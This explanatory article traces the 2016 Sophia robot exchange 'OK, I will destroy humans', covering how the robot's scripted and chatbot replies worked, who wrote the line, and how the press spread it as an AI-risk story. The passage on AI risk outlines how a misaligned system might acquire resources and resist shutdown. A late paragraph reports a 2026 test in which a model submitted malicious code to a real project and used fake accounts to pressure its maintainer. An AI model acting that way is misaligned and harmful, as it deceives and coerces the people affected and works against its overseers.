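# The Sophia robot's 2016 debut and the "I will destroy humans" exchange

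## Sophia's first month and what was said on camera

Sophia is a humanoid robot that the Hong Kong company Hanson Robotics first showed to the public in March 2016 at South by Southwest (SXSW), a yearly technology, film and music festival in Austin, Texas. In a video that the business news channel CNBC posted that month, the company's founder, David Hanson, asked the robot, "Do you want to destroy humans?" It answered, "OK, I will destroy humans." Hanson, who had meant the question as a joke, laughed. The clip spread, and journalists later used it in stories about the dangers of artificial intelligence. In November 2017, the founding editor of Business Insider UK called it "the infamous video" (Edwards, 2017).

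### David Hanson and his company

Hanson came to robots from art. The fullest account of his training, *Sophia Robot* (Riccio, 2021), is by an insider. Thomas Riccio is a theatre director who taught Hanson when he was a doctoral student at the University of Texas at Dallas and has written characters for his robots, on and off, since 2005. Hanson took a bachelor's degree in animation, film and media at the Rhode Island School of Design in 1996, then worked for Disney as a sculptor, and in 2007 completed a doctorate in aesthetic studies with a dissertation on the aesthetics of humanlike robots. Riccio writes that Hanson "is not trained as an engineer or computer scientist". Hanson described a somewhat more technical background in an interview with Jewell (2018) for the World Intellectual Property Organization. He said he had studied some computer science, built his first humanoid robot in the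 early 1990s, and moved from sculpture into robotics development at Disney Imagineering, the division that designs Disney's theme parks.

AI Magazine (2022) dates the founding of Hanson Robotics to 2007, in Texas, but Riccio remembers Hanson, his mother Elaine and her boyfriend Bill Hicks working together two years earlier in a Dallas duplex, baking trial batches of artificial skin in Hicks's kitchen oven. They made robot heads modeled on Albert Einstein and the science fiction writer Philip K. Dick, which drew reporters but had no market. The next robot was Zeno, a 24-inch boy that Hanson hoped to sell in large numbers, but it never worked properly. The State of Texas had put in a million dollars, and the lab closed when that funding stopped after two years. Hanson later sold control of Zeno to an investor.

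A 2014 competition sponsored by Hong Kong to start a local robotics industry rescued the company. Hanson won, and the prize brought cash, free office and lab space, and the means to hire Ben Goertzel, a well-known AI researcher, as chief scientist. In early 2016 Hanson Robotics worked out of a crowded lab on an upper floor of a 23-storey industrial block in the Fo Tan district. It had long attracted media attention but had struggled to make money.

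It made social robots, which are built to converse with people and show expressions rather than do physical work. The idea was well over a decade old by then. Fortune (2014) credits the first one, a robot for children called Kismet, to the researcher Cynthia Breazeal, who argued that people respond to humanlike robots much as they respond to other people. She held that people empathize and cooperate more with a robot that can show expression than with one that has a flat manner. Riccio concludes that a social robot succeeds by portraying human attributes well, rather than by doing a job as a factory robot does. He compares it to an actor, and adds that the audience cannot know what a performer, human or robot, understands or feels, and does not need to.

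### February and March 2016

Hanson Robotics treats 14 February 2016 as Sophia's birthday and marked the fourth anniversary with a post on its website (Hanson Robotics, 2020). The speaker biography in RSA Conference's *Sophia the Robot* also describes the robot as "born in Hong Kong" on that date. According to Riccio, Sophia first moved and spoke in Fo Tan that same month.

Both The Sociable's *Walk This Way* (2018) and Know Your Meme, an online encyclopedia of internet culture, say Sophia was activated on 19 April 2015. "April 2015" also appears on the company's own website, in Hanson Robotics' *Giulio di Sturco on Photographing Sophia the Robot*, but the company only republished that text from the camera maker Canon. February 2016 has better support, since both the company and a man who worked for it give that date. The two dates may mark different stages of the build, because engineers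 assemble and switch on such a machine in pieces, and "activated" could refer to more than one stage. The robot told the reporter for CIO's *Meet Sophia, the female humanoid robot and newest SXSW celebrity* that it had been alive for six months, but that figure came from its preprogrammed backstory and fits neither date.

The machine that went to Austin a month later was a head and torso with no working legs. Hanson had modelled the face partly on Audrey Hepburn and partly on his wife, and had sculpted it in clay before his team cast it in Frubber, the company's patented artificial skin. Frubber is a soft, light polymer, though some reports wrongly call it "patented silicon". According to Riccio, unlike the silicone and latex that other robot makers use, it folds into expressions with little power, so small motors behind the face can move it. Reports usually gave the number of expressions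 as 62, though some said "more than 60" or "over 62", and The Escapist's *Female Robot Wants a Family, Then to Destroy Humanity* includes neck movements in the total. Cameras in the eyes let the software find a face and hold eye contact with it. The back of the skull was transparent so that people could see the electronics.

The SXSW schedule entry *The Holy Grail* (2016) lists Sophia for an hour on the afternoon of Sunday 13 March at the Austin Convention Center, with Hanson and Goertzel among the presenters. The blurb invited people to interact with a robot that "spontaneously tracks human faces, listens to speech and generates a natural language response".

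The following night, the robot appeared at a party in the Driskill Hotel, wearing a navy skirt suit and a black wig. Paste's *Sophia and Geminoid* records the conversation. When asked about the future of intelligent machines, the robot replied, "Searching, searching, please stand by". When somebody asked how it felt about people, it said it hadn't thought much about them and so had no good answer. Hanson told the room that "a part of her brain may have collapsed", and the robot repeated the remark back to him. He explained that his team had been adding new layers to the software quickly, which stops some of it from working. CIO's reporter, who got 20 minutes with Sophia during the festival, had similar difficulty. The team first had to connect the robot to Wi-Fi and a laptop, and the reporter then found its comprehension "elementary at best".

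Sophia was a prototype holding live conversations with strangers in noisy places. Still, when it appeared before an audience on 14 March, it had nothing to say about people. CNBC posted its video on 16 March, according to Know Your Meme.

### The video

CNBC titled the segment "Hot Robot At SXSW Says She Wants To Destroy Humans", as quoted in Furness's *'I will destroy all humans,' Audrey Hepburn-inspired robot tells its creator*. Several outlets described the segment within days, but they quote much the same lines in different orders, so the order of the earlier parts is a reconstruction. The position of the exchange about destroying humans is more certain, since TheBlaze's *'I Will Destroy Humans'* (17 March 2016) puts it near the end of the interview and The Escapist puts it "as the demonstration was ending".

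Hanson begins by saying that the robots are meant for health care, therapy, education and customer service. He describes Sophia's camera eyes and claims that the robot can understand speech and remember a conversation and the speaker's face, which "will allow her to get smarter over time". He then says the goal is for Sophia to be "as conscious, creative and capable as any human", as worded in RedOrbit's *Sophia the robot is too creepy and humanlike*.

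Hanson combined two goals in one sentence. The first, a machine as capable as any human, would be artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do the full range of intellectual tasks that people can do. Nobody had built such a machine in 2016, and the robot beside Hanson had trouble with small talk. Greshko (2018) told National Geographic readers in *Meet Sophia, the Robot That Looks Almost Human* that no robot had yet achieved AGI. Hanson Robotics conceded this in its *Press Kit* (2019), adding that it was working on it. The second goal, consciousness, is separate because a machine might do everything a person can do and feel nothing.

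He also predicted that within 20 years robots like this one "will walk among us", and will help people, play with them and teach them, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Robot Sophia could be a glimpse into the future*. He said the AI would develop until the robots would "truly be our friends". RedOrbit reports that he went on to say such friendships would bring people closer to one another as well as to robots.

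Sophia's own lines match this closely. The robot says it is interested in design, technology and the environment, and that it could be "an ambassador" who helps people use new tools. It hopes to go to school, study, make art, start a business and "even have my own home and family", but says it is "not considered a legal person" and cannot yet do these things. Mic's *Startlingly Creepy and Lifelike Robot Named Sophia Wants to “Destroy All Humans”* reports all of this largely at face value, as the robot's hopes. The sentences are longer and better formed than those in the Driskill transcript from the same week, with a joke at the end, and they sound written.

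Hanson then asks, "Do you want to destroy humans?" and adds, "Please say no." Sophia answers, "OK, I will destroy humans", with a smile, according to The Escapist. Of these accounts, only RedOrbit reports that Hanson laughs in response, says "No! I take it back", and tells the robot not to destroy humans.

He was joking about something he took seriously. At the Driskill he had told the audience that robots would have to "share some values with us" if they were to be on our side. Inverse's *This Humanoid Robot Used SXSW to Gather Data on Humans* quotes him hoping that time spent among people would help prevent the "possible dangers" of building very intelligent machines "that don't care". At a meeting at IBM in New York that same March, Riccio records, Hanson argued that humanity needed machines wiser and more ethical than itself, and that without them "we're doomed". The question in the video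 puts this worry in the form familiar from films, and it is the one question many viewers would have wanted to ask.

Sources differ on where the exchange took place. Mic places it in Hanson's demonstration at the festival, and The Christian Science Monitor reports that Sophia spoke its lines about school and family to "a small audience" in Austin. The Monitor covered the demonstration at some length but left the exchange out. RedOrbit, Inverse and Furness all place the exchange in an interview with CNBC. Both accounts could be true if CNBC filmed at the festival, as the title of its segment suggests. Either way, the words are known through CNBC's edited segment, which does not show whether there was an earlier take or what Hanson and the robot had said just before.

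### Which words

The early accounts mostly agree on Sophia's answer. TheBlaze, RedOrbit, The Escapist and Inverse all print it as "OK, I will destroy humans", with some variation in the spelling of "OK", and Know Your Meme has the same wording.

Furness is the exception. In that account, Hanson asks whether Sophia wants to destroy "all" humans, and Sophia replies that it will destroy "all" humans. Mic's headline also includes "all" inside quotation marks, though the article uses only "humans". The text of Edwards's article quotes the line without "all", but a photo caption adds the word and changes the verb, describing the robot as wanting to "kill all humans".

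The shorter wording is very probably right. Furness also leaves out "Please say no", which TheBlaze, RedOrbit, Mic and The Escapist all include, so that transcription looks generally inexact. The outlets' agreement on the shorter wording is a bit weaker as evidence than their number suggests, because Mic and The Escapist both credit the technology site CNET and may have taken their wording from there. But TheBlaze and RedOrbit quote the question and answer in full, and their versions match.

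A smaller slip, replacing Sophia's "will" with "want", matters more. Riccio, who attributes the line to one of the company's writers, remembers it as "Okay, I want to destroy humans." In CNBC's title, the robot also says what it "wants". In the early accounts, Hanson's question uses "want" and Sophia's answer uses "will". Mic took that answer as a yes, which is a possible reading, but "OK, I will" is a more natural reply to an instruction than to a question about what you want.

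## How Sophia came to give that answer

When somebody speaks to Sophia, the robot records the speech and sends it over the internet to Google's servers, which return it as one line of lowercase text without punctuation. Software on the robot compares that line with the chat script, a store of replies written by people, and picks a reply that matches the words. A speech program then reads the reply aloud while small motors move the face. Audrey Brown, one of Sophia's first writers, described the first half of this process to Riccio in October 2018, two and a half years after the CNBC video, and some details may have changed in between.

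### From microphone to voice

If the system already worked this way in 2016, Hanson's question reached the chat script as "do you want to destroy humans", perhaps followed without a break by "please say no". Without a question mark, only the word order showed that it was a question.

Brown said that most failures came from converting speech to text. The service favored American English so heavily that even British visitors sometimes put on American accents to get better answers, and it usually failed on sentences with three or four clauses. Goertzel makes a similar complaint to the AI researcher Lex Fridman in the AI Podcast's *Sophia is not AGI*, saying that no speech software of the time could cope with Hong Kong accents, so the robot "always sounded stupid". Hanson's question was about as easy as any the system got, because he is American and used only six words.

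The software next looks for a scripted prompt that matches what the person said. Riccio reproduces samples from the spreadsheets behind Hanson's earlier robots, which list a prompt such as "tell me a joke" above the reply it should produce. The words of the prompt can appear in any combination. Sophia's version also considers which replies it has used recently, to add variety. When nothing matches, the robot gives a default line. For the Einstein robot, Riccio wrote an apology for having been lost in thought about black holes, so that a processing failure would seem like absent-mindedness. Sophia's "Searching, searching, please stand by" at the Driskill Hotel looks like the same kind of default.

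Writers also type tags into the replies, and each tag sets off a programmed movement such as a nod, a yawn or an amused look. Sophia's smile as it said it would destroy humans could have come from such a tag, in which case the writer chose the smile along with the words.

The company published much of the robot's software as open source. Hanson Robotics' *HEAD*, an undated copy of that code, describes the software as a "full theatrical performance pipeline" and includes a tool for scripting performances. It runs only on the April 2014 version of the Ubuntu operating system, which suggests that it is closer in date to the video than Brown's account is. Its standard chatbot uses AIML, a long-established format for pairing prompts with replies.

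### Three ways to run the robot

The chat script was not the only source of Sophia's words. In June 2018 Goertzel listed three control systems that the company had used, repeating a description he had first published the previous autumn:

- a "timeline editor" for speeches prepared in advance, and occasionally for media interviews where the company knew the questions beforehand (scripted mode);
- a chatbot that picks from a large stock of templated replies using context and "a limited level of understanding", and sometimes takes an answer from the web or generates one with a statistical model (chatbot mode);
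- OpenCog, an experimental system designed with AGI in mind.

OpenCog probably wasn't used in the exchange. Goertzel wrote in the 2018 post that it had become stable enough to control Sophia in real time only in the previous few months, and that most public appearances had used the other two systems. OpenCog did run some demonstrations in 2016, including a conversation at an AGI conference that drew largely on statistical models of Philip K. Dick's novels.

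Riccio reports that Jeanne Lim, then the company's chief marketing officer, said in a conversation that at first 90% of Sophia's events were scripted. Based on that figure, a script is the natural first guess, but the figure is a recollection from 2018 and may refer mainly to conference appearances rather than interviews. Goertzel says that scripts were used for interviews only "occasionally", and that he and Hanson preferred to appear with Sophia when they could not predict what it would say next.

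A person could also steer the robot during a conversation. According to Hanson Robotics' *Sophia*, an undated page on the company's website, the robot's hybrid mode mixes automatic replies with lines that staff have written and help to navigate. *Loving AI* (Goertzel, Mossbridge and colleagues, 2017) describes a small example from an experiment in which Sophia guided people through meditation. The team watched a transcript on a laptop in the corridor, noticed that the robot had said nothing for eight minutes, and prompted it to go on.

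Goertzel told Fridman that in an earlier test with the Philip K. Dick android, a colleague in another room had controlled the android's side of the conversation without the visitors' knowledge. Even after the team showed them the man at the controls, the visitors still believed they had been talking to Dick. Goertzel also admitted that he could not tell within three or four minutes which of Sophia's three systems was running, and someone watching a short, edited video has even less evidence to judge from.

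### Who wrote the line

The strongest evidence of who wrote the line is in Riccio's 2021 article. He lists several provocative lines, including "Okay, I want to destroy humans" and "This is a good beginning to my plan to dominate the human race". He writes that Brown produced them while Sophia's character was taking shape, and that they "did what they were designed to do: draw media attention". Brown, a former DJ and a friend of Hanson's wife, was the robot's main writer until 2018.

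Riccio was well placed to find this out. He had written for Hanson's robots since 2005, he corresponded with Brown, and he met Hanson in New York on 16 March 2016, the day CNBC posted the video. He also admires the project, so he had little motive to invent a story about its staff using a threat to get publicity. But he rejoined the company only in 2018. He says Brown wrote the lines before then, so he seems to have learned about them afterwards.

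Riccio's documentation is weaker than his statement. For the quotations, he cites "Selections from the Sophia chatbot", dated 2017, rather than a log or script of the interview. The selections can show that the chat script contained such a line by 2017, but not that it was there in March 2016. A writer might have added it later because the video had become famous.

Brown may also not have written the line alone. Riccio says in a footnote that he cites an individual when one person clearly wrote a script alone, and otherwise cites the writing team. Here he names Brown in the text but cites the team. Elsewhere in the article he quotes the answer in the video as "Okay, yes, I want to destroy humans", so he gives two versions, and neither has the "will" of the early press accounts. Brown probably did write a line like this one, but it is less certain that the robot was delivering Brown's line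 when it answered Hanson.

### Threats from earlier robots

The company had made jokes of this kind before. Riccio says that he and Hanson wanted compassionate robots to counter the ones in popular culture, which mostly enslave, replace or exterminate people, but their characters also played on the fear of such robots. Furness, who called Sophia's answer a "slip of the tongue", compared it with the Philip K. Dick android's promise to keep a journalist "warm and safe in my people zoo", which had circulated in 2015. The writers had deliberately made that character paranoid, modelling it on the novelist. When it could not parse what a visitor said, one of its default responses was to demand to know whether the visitor was really human.

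A clearer precedent is BINA48, a robot portrait of Bina Rothblatt that her spouse, the entrepreneur Martine Rothblatt, commissioned in 2007. Riccio reproduces part of its chat script from October 2008, which he credits to himself and Hanson. The scripted reply to the prompt "what happens when you see a human face?" is a long, rambling account of how the brain processes faces. Near the end, it has a tag for a nod, followed by "I'm going to take over the world someday" and a claim that people's fear is a form of respect that the robot will harness as a leader.

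Hanson's robots were answering harmless questions with scripted threats more than seven years before the CNBC interview. Sophia may have inherited some of those lines. According to Riccio, its character was reworked from the earlier robots' chatbots because writing a new chat script from scratch took too much time and money.

### Three explanations

The following explanations of why the robot said "OK, I will destroy humans" are all inferences from how the system worked and from early accounts of the video.

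The answer may have been scripted for the occasion. In scripted mode, somebody enters the answer before filming and the robot delivers it on cue, without using speech recognition. "Please say no" would then be either the set-up to a joke or an improvisation that had no effect on the answer. This would explain the good timing, and Hanson, who asked the questions, ran the company and could have arranged it. If this explanation is right, an event script or timeline file from March 2016 should contain the line, and earlier takes or rehearsals should have the same words in the same place. Hanson's laugh and his "I take it back" suggest surprise, but only weakly, since Riccio describes him as something of a showman and he could have been playing along. The polish of Sophia's other lines is also weak evidence for scripted mode, because people wrote the replies in the chat script too.

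Sophia's answer may have been a joke that a writer had stored in the chat script, which the software selected because it found "destroy" and "humans" in the incoming text. Hanson might have known that the script held jokes about killing people without knowing which one he would get. If this explanation is right, a copy of the script from before the interview should contain the line, and other questions with the same keywords, such as "Will robots destroy humans?", should sometimes produce it. The slightly poor fit between "Do you want to" and "I will" would be unsurprising, since one stored reply has to serve for many questions.

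Sophia's chat script can answer a question with a stored line that nobody intended for that question. At the 2019 Web Summit, a technology conference in Lisbon, somebody asked Sophia whether it had ever been in love or was capable of it. The robot answered, "No. I don't do sexual activities." *Sophia the Robot Says She Doesn't Have Sex, Confusing Creators* (Robitzki, 2019) reports an explanation from Amit Kumar Pundley, the company's president and chief technology officer. He said that nobody had scripted the answer for that moment. The chatbot had recognized only a few words of the question, confused love with sex, and pulled a reply from its offline database with "no serious reasoning".

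The software might instead have treated Hanson's question as an instruction and agreed to carry it out. AIML lets a writer leave a gap in a prompt and copy whatever fills it into the reply, so a single rule could turn "do you want to" plus any phrase into "OK, I will" plus the same phrase. The rule would be sensible in a helpful robot, because people often make requests that way. For example, "Do you want to sing a song?" would get "OK, I will sing a song."

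This explanation accounts best for the word "will". If it is correct, "Do you want to help humans?" should have produced "OK, I will help humans." The explanation also assumes that the software missed or ignored "please say no", since a system that followed instructions should have followed that one.

Two observations give the misreading explanation some support. At the Driskill the robot had repeated one of Hanson's remarks back to him, so the software could reuse a speaker's words in some form. And when Edwards (2017), in *An interview with the artificially intelligent robot Sophia*, asked, "How do you know when to ask me a question?", the robot answered "Alright", as though he had given an order. But other replies in the same interview had no connection to the question. When Edwards asked how the robot learned things, it asked for his opinions on the Bitcoin bubble. "Alright" may have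 been just another bad match, and none of the published descriptions of Sophia's chat script includes the kind of rule that the misreading explanation requires.

People asked Sophia many questions that week, and a news channel editing a short segment would naturally keep the most startling answer. This makes it more believable that such a good joke was an accident than it would be if the robot had answered only one question.

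The keyword explanation has slightly more support than the others. BINA48's chat script contains this sort of joke, and Riccio found the line about destroying humans among Sophia's chatbot replies, which he distinguishes from the scripts for events. A prepared line is nearly as likely, because much of Sophia's early work was scripted. Staff could also have combined the two methods by having an operator choose a stored reply by hand.

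The company may have records that would settle the matter. Pundley checked the robot's chat history in 2019 to find out what had gone wrong, and a similar history for March 2016 would show what text the software had received and where the reply came from. CNBC's unedited footage and Brown's recollection would also help. Riccio notes that the software is open source but the written content is proprietary, so outsiders can't trace the reply from the published code.

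### Why no intention is needed

To intend to destroy humans, the robot would have to represent, in some form, what humans are and what destroying them involves, and it would need a goal that affected what it did next. In scripted mode, the robot plays back a line. In chatbot mode, the software matches "destroy" as a string of letters and retrieves a reply, or copies the word from the question into its answer. None of these steps requires a plan, and after the robot speaks, the software can wait for the next line of text.

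Goertzel, who had reason to present the system well, told Fridman that Sophia had "a lot of AI" but no AGI. He said the robot had to talk fluently about sport, the weather or whatever conference it was attending, without any experience to connect the words to what they referred to.

If Brown or a colleague wrote the line, the writer did intend something by it, which according to Riccio was to get attention. The same reasoning applies to the robot's friendlier answers. When Edwards asked Sophia in 2017 whether it liked human beings, it replied, "I love them," which is no better evidence of affection than the earlier answer is of malice.

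## How the clip spread and became a story about AI risk

CNBC's title for the video, "Hot Robot At SXSW Says She Wants To Destroy Humans", gave no hint that Hanson was joking. Most journalists who wrote about the exchange seem not to have been in the room. They worked from CNBC's segment or another outlet's account of it, and small changes in wording built up as they copied.

### The first two weeks

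TheBlaze, a conservative American news site, published its version on 17 March 2016, a day after CNBC's upload. It reported that the robot had "admitted to wanting to destroy humans", which implied that the robot really had such a wish. The technology site CNET also covered the video early enough for others to borrow from it. The Escapist links to a CNET address containing the words "crazy-eyed robot wants a family and to destroy all humans", and its own headline is nearly a paraphrase of them. CNET's wording may also explain why Mic added the word "all" in its headline.

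The story reached Britain within days. The British entertainment site JOE (2016) ran a piece on 19 March, and the tabloid Mirror also published a version. Epicstream, another entertainment site, credits the Mirror in reporting a "chilling revelation", while *Artificial Intelligence Robot claims it will destroy human race*, on the computer security site Hackread, reports a "shocking revelation". Both articles say that Sophia will work in theme parks and care facilities. Hanson doesn't include theme parks among the uses he lists in the video, so Hackread probably drew on the Mirror too.

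On 20 March a user of the discussion site MetaFilter posted the video under the title *Hey, sexy mama... Wanna kill all humans?* (2016). The line comes from Bender, a robot in the cartoon series *Futurama*. Similar borrowing may explain why the photo caption on Edwards's article the following year included "kill all humans".

The video gained over 9.6 million views and 15,400 comments "within two years", according to Know Your Meme, the best available source for its audience. The figure is rough because the site's users write its entries and this one gives no date for the count. Many of the views may have come after October 2017, when Saudi Arabia announced at an investment conference that it had made Sophia a citizen and the robot became much more famous. Edwards interviewed it the next month, and Business Insider's *Watch this viral video of Sophia* reported more than 18 million views and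 215,000 shares for that interview on Facebook. Facebook counted a view after three seconds, so its figure and YouTube's aren't directly comparable.

Television also helped. Sophia and Hanson filmed an interview with Charlie Rose for the CBS program *60 Minutes* in New York in March 2016, and CBS broadcast it on 9 October. Riccio writes that Sophia's popularity and "wide media coverage" pulled the company "from the margins of pop culture into the mainstream". Citing Hanson, he puts the robot's fee by 2018 at $30,000 to $50,000 per appearance. He is describing several years of publicity, and nobody can say how much of it came from the "I will destroy humans" line.

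### What the coverage made of it

Journalists framed the exchange in several ways, often within a single article, through their choice of headline, emphasis and comparison.

Hackread went furthest in treating the remark as a threat, saying that Sophia "makes her intentions clear" and later referring to "her murderous claim". Its closing paragraphs undercut this by citing the futurologist Ian Pearson, who saw no reason to assume that a super-intelligent machine would be hostile, though he thought it could be. They also cite tests at the University of Illinois that put the most advanced machines level with a four-year-old child. Hackread also misquoted Hanson's hopes for robot friends. JOE quotes him as saying that they would "rehumanize us", but Hackread prints "dehumanize".

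The Escapist and Mic told readers that Hanson was joking. The Escapist joked along, ending its account with "And so it begins". Mic argued that the answer "might sound alarming, but really highlights the android's intelligence", but none of the likely explanations for the answer supports that claim.

Other writers focused on Sophia's face. The Christian Science Monitor attributed viewers' discomfort to the "uncanny valley", the revulsion some people feel toward figures that look almost, but not exactly, natural. It quoted Alyssa Danigelis of Discovery News, who found the head "just as frightening as the robotic beasts" made by Boston Dynamics. CIO called Sophia an "instant sensation" at the festival and compared it with the robot in *Ex Machina*, a 2015 film in which a humanlike female machine deceives its maker and helps to kill him. Some people were uneasy about Sophia regardless of its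 answer, and the film gave them a story that matched their unease.

CNBC had called the robot "hot", which invited a sexual reading, and commenters in the MetaFilter thread discussed it at length. One thought that a sex robot would be "first and foremost in the average person's mind". Another called Sophia a "psychotic supermodel robot" and found the idea of robots caring for people in need "horrific". The comment that drew the most approval was by someone who said they had known Hanson since high school. They defended his wish to build robot caregivers and complained that the technology press focused mainly on how lifelike his machines were. Hardly anyone discussed Sophia's threat, apart from a few jokes.

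A few articles used the robot to raise larger questions. JOE asked whether humans and "super-intelligent computers" could coexist, work together or fall in love. Inverse joked about the exchange, then discussed why Hanson wanted robots to spend time among people, quoting his worry about advanced machines "that don't care". Hanson's quote was the closest any of these early articles came to the argument AI safety researchers make.

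### "Please say no"

The outlets differed in how much of Hanson's side of the exchange they kept:

| Outlet | "Please say no" | Sign that Hanson was joking |
|---|---|---|
| TheBlaze | Kept | None |
| Hackread | Kept | None |
| Epicstream | Kept | "jokingly asked" |
| The Escapist | Kept | "jokingly asked" |
| Mic | Kept | "jested" |
| Furness | Left out | Hanson "egged on" the robot |
| Inverse | Left out | A quip about turning down the robot's "comedy levels" |
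| RedOrbit | Kept | Hanson laughs and takes it back |

Including Hanson's plea, "Please say no", did not make an account less alarming. The plea sets up a joke when a laugh follows it, but without the laugh Hanson can sound frightened of a machine that ignores him. Hackread used the plea that way. Epicstream said that Hanson was joking but still attributed "a murderous agenda" to Sophia. Furness left the plea out but was fairer than either, because he told readers that the threat was "to some extent provoked".

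Later writers also left out Hanson's "No! I take it back", which would have been harder to misread. Edwards mentioned in 2017 that the robot had been "prodded by its creator". The Rumpus' *Sophia Hanson Wants to Believe* (2019) kept the plea but left out what Hanson said after the robot's answer, and presented the exchange as an earlier case of the "dark plan" that Sophia had joked about on *The Tonight Show*.

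*Threat or Trailblazer*, a thesis by a Utrecht University student, examined 111 English-language online news articles about Sophia through close reading and topic modeling, a statistical method that finds groups of words that tend to occur together. The student gathered the articles by hand, so they may not represent all coverage. They contained traces of moral panic, and several of their recurring topics made the robot seem more competent than it was. These findings are related because a threat from Sophia is frightening only if Sophia can understand and act, which a company selling social robots would also like people to believe.

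The philosophers Jaana Parviainen and Mark Coeckelbergh interpret Sophia's world tour as a "political choreography" that boosts the market for social robots, according to Tampere University's *AI politics behind the Sophia robot's media performance*. Their interpretation concerns the tour as a whole and does not prove that anybody planned the CNBC exchange, but it fits Riccio's statement that the company's writers wanted such lines to draw attention.

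Similar questions were still making news in 2023. Fortune (2023) covered an event at which a journalist asked Ameca, a humanoid robot built by Engineered Arts, whether it would rebel against its creator. Someone also asked Grace, a medical robot, whether it would destroy millions of jobs. Unlike Sophia in 2016, Grace gave a reassuring answer, saying that it would not replace any. Goertzel, whom Fortune names as Grace's creator, was beside the robot and asked whether it was sure.

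### From the clip to AI risk

AI risk is the possibility that AI systems cause serious harm, up to human extinction. EDI Weekly's *"I will destroy humans" says life-like robot* presented the exchange as possible evidence of this risk, asking in its headline whether Elon Musk's claim that AI threatens mankind "may be justified". The article acknowledged that the answer might have been a glitch or a joke, but it attributed Hanson's question to an unnamed journalist, who "begs" the robot to say no. It also suggested that Musk's comparison of AI with North Korea had inspired the question, but Musk made that comparison in August 2017, seventeen months after CNBC posted the video.

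Musk's warnings were part of a debate that predated Sophia. In 2014, Stephen Hawking said that AI could end the human race, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which argued for taking the danger seriously. In the book and most of the research that followed, the danger doesn't depend on a machine hating people.

The argument starts with developers who want a system to do something useful. They specify a goal, or train the system until its behavior looks right to them, but it ends up pursuing something slightly different from what they meant. The difference does little harm while the system is weak, but a much more capable system could pursue the same goal by means its developers never thought of. More money, computing power and access would help with almost any goal, and being switched off would not, so such a system would tend to acquire resources and resist shutdown.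 People could then come to harm because they were in the way or because they needed the same resources.

This argument does not depend on an AI declaring hostility. A system that understood its position would have good reason not to threaten anyone, since a threat would prompt somebody to switch it off. Critics doubt that training will produce goals of this kind, or that systems will become powerful enough to act on them before anyone notices. Sophia's answer is not evidence for either side, because it did not come from a goal.

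Microsoft's chatbot Tay is a better example, though a small one, of a system doing what its makers did not intend. The company released it on Twitter on 23 March 2016, a week after CNBC posted its video, and withdrew it within about a day because it was posting racist messages. On 24 March, under the heading "it's not the robots that are the problem, it's the humans", a MetaFilter commenter added the news to the Sophia thread as "somewhat related".

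People supplied the offensive words in both cases. Sophia's line probably came from Hanson Robotics' own writers, who could have deleted it, while Tay's came from strangers who had worked out how to make the chatbot repeat or imitate them. Microsoft found out what it had released by watching Tay in public. Neither Tay nor Sophia wished to hurt anybody, but Microsoft had lost control of a working product, and there is no sign that Hanson Robotics ever lost control of Sophia.

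A case from July 2026 is almost the reverse of Sophia's, because the evidence was what a model did. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a test of models' hacking skills by the UK's AI Security Institute, with open internet access and some safety filters off. During the test, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer into accepting it. AISI found no real-world harm. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the scenario in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people.

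### Do such stories help or hurt?

Some people complain that killer-robot stories make a serious subject look silly. The physicist Max Tegmark argues in his book *Life 3.0* (2017) that malice is a distraction and that we should worry about very competent machines whose goals differ from ours. The Sophia clip adds another problem because it is so easy to debunk. Someone who first hears about AI risk through "OK, I will destroy humans", and then learns about the chat script, could reasonably conclude that the whole worry is based on a scripted performance.

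The case for this coverage is that hardly anyone would otherwise read about AI risk. Despite its mistakes, EDI Weekly's article goes on to report a New York Comic Con panel at which the novelist Annalee Newitz said that AI is flawed because flawed people build it and supply its data. The article then dismisses sentient robots of the kind seen in films and raises the questions of what would stop someone from using ordinary robots to commit crimes and whether legislation could help. Readers drawn in by the threatening robot would have reached these sensible questions.

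Judging by the 2016 articles, the complaint is the stronger of the two. Most of them reported the robot's answer without explaining how AI might do harm. Hackread left Pearson's caution to the end, and Inverse mentioned indifference only by quoting Hanson. A writer can use the clip to lead readers to the real argument only if they know that argument, and in March 2016 few of these writers showed any sign of knowing it.

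### Evidence about public opinion

*Robots in the Danger Zone* (Robb, Ahmad and colleagues, 2020) draws on a theory from social psychology that people gather as few facts as they can and fill the gaps with mental shortcuts, mostly picked up from mass media. It cites a British survey of 1,078 people in which 85% said they had heard of AI but most had a distorted understanding of it. If the theory is right, a short, memorable clip is the sort of thing people would use as a shortcut. It is therefore plausible that coverage like this changed minds, but neither the theory nor the survey shows that it did.

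News about robots was mostly neutral in these years. *Public vs Media Opinion on Robots* (Javaheri, Moghadamnejad and colleagues, 2019) examined about 17,000 items from Google News and Bing News, mostly from 2011 to 2018, and about 38,000 tweets from mid-2018. The researchers scored each text with standard lists of positive and negative words and grouped texts with similar scores. On average, 28% of the news items fell into positive groups, compared with 42% of the tweets, and roughly three quarters of the news was neutral. Only the Twitter data had a negative group, which contained 10% of the tweets. In the sample that the researchers read by hand, most of that group concerned sex robots.

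Hackread's tone seems to have been unusual by these figures, but the method could easily miss this kind of framing. An article that mentions friendship, health care and education as well as destruction may score as neutral or even positive, whatever its headline. The study, which does not mention Sophia, also can't show whether the news influenced the public, because it compares eight years of articles with a short run of tweets.

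Surveys show less positive attitudes toward robots than Twitter does. Robb and colleagues cite one covering 27 European countries that found negative attitudes toward robots between 2012 and 2017, most strongly toward robots that assist people at work. The two results can both be right, since people who tweet about robots don't represent Europeans as a whole.

Robb and colleagues also tested the effect of direct experience with robots. At a Royal Society science exhibition in 2019, visitors steered small robots through simulations of dangerous offshore work, such as moving hazardous waste. The team gave a short quiz to people who had tried the exhibit and people who had not. Exposure affected younger people's views about the future of robots in hazardous places, but not older people's. Brief contact can evidently make some difference, at least on the day, but handling robots and talking to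 researchers is very different from watching a joke on YouTube.

None of these studies measured the effect of the Sophia clip. An experiment could show some people the exchange with Hanson's laugh and retraction, show others a version that stops at "I will destroy humans", and ask both groups what they think of AI, immediately afterward and again some weeks later.

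## How Hanson Robotics replied

Hanson Robotics does not seem to have issued a formal statement about the exchange, though a tweet or short notice from 2016 could have since disappeared. The company's web page about Sophia doesn't mention the exchange, and no executive is known to have explained the answer as Pundley explained the robot's remark about sexual activities in 2019. Interviewers kept asking Sophia about the line, and most of what amounts to a company reply came from the robot itself. Staff wrote those answers, or most of the stock of answers that the software chose from.

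### What the robot said next

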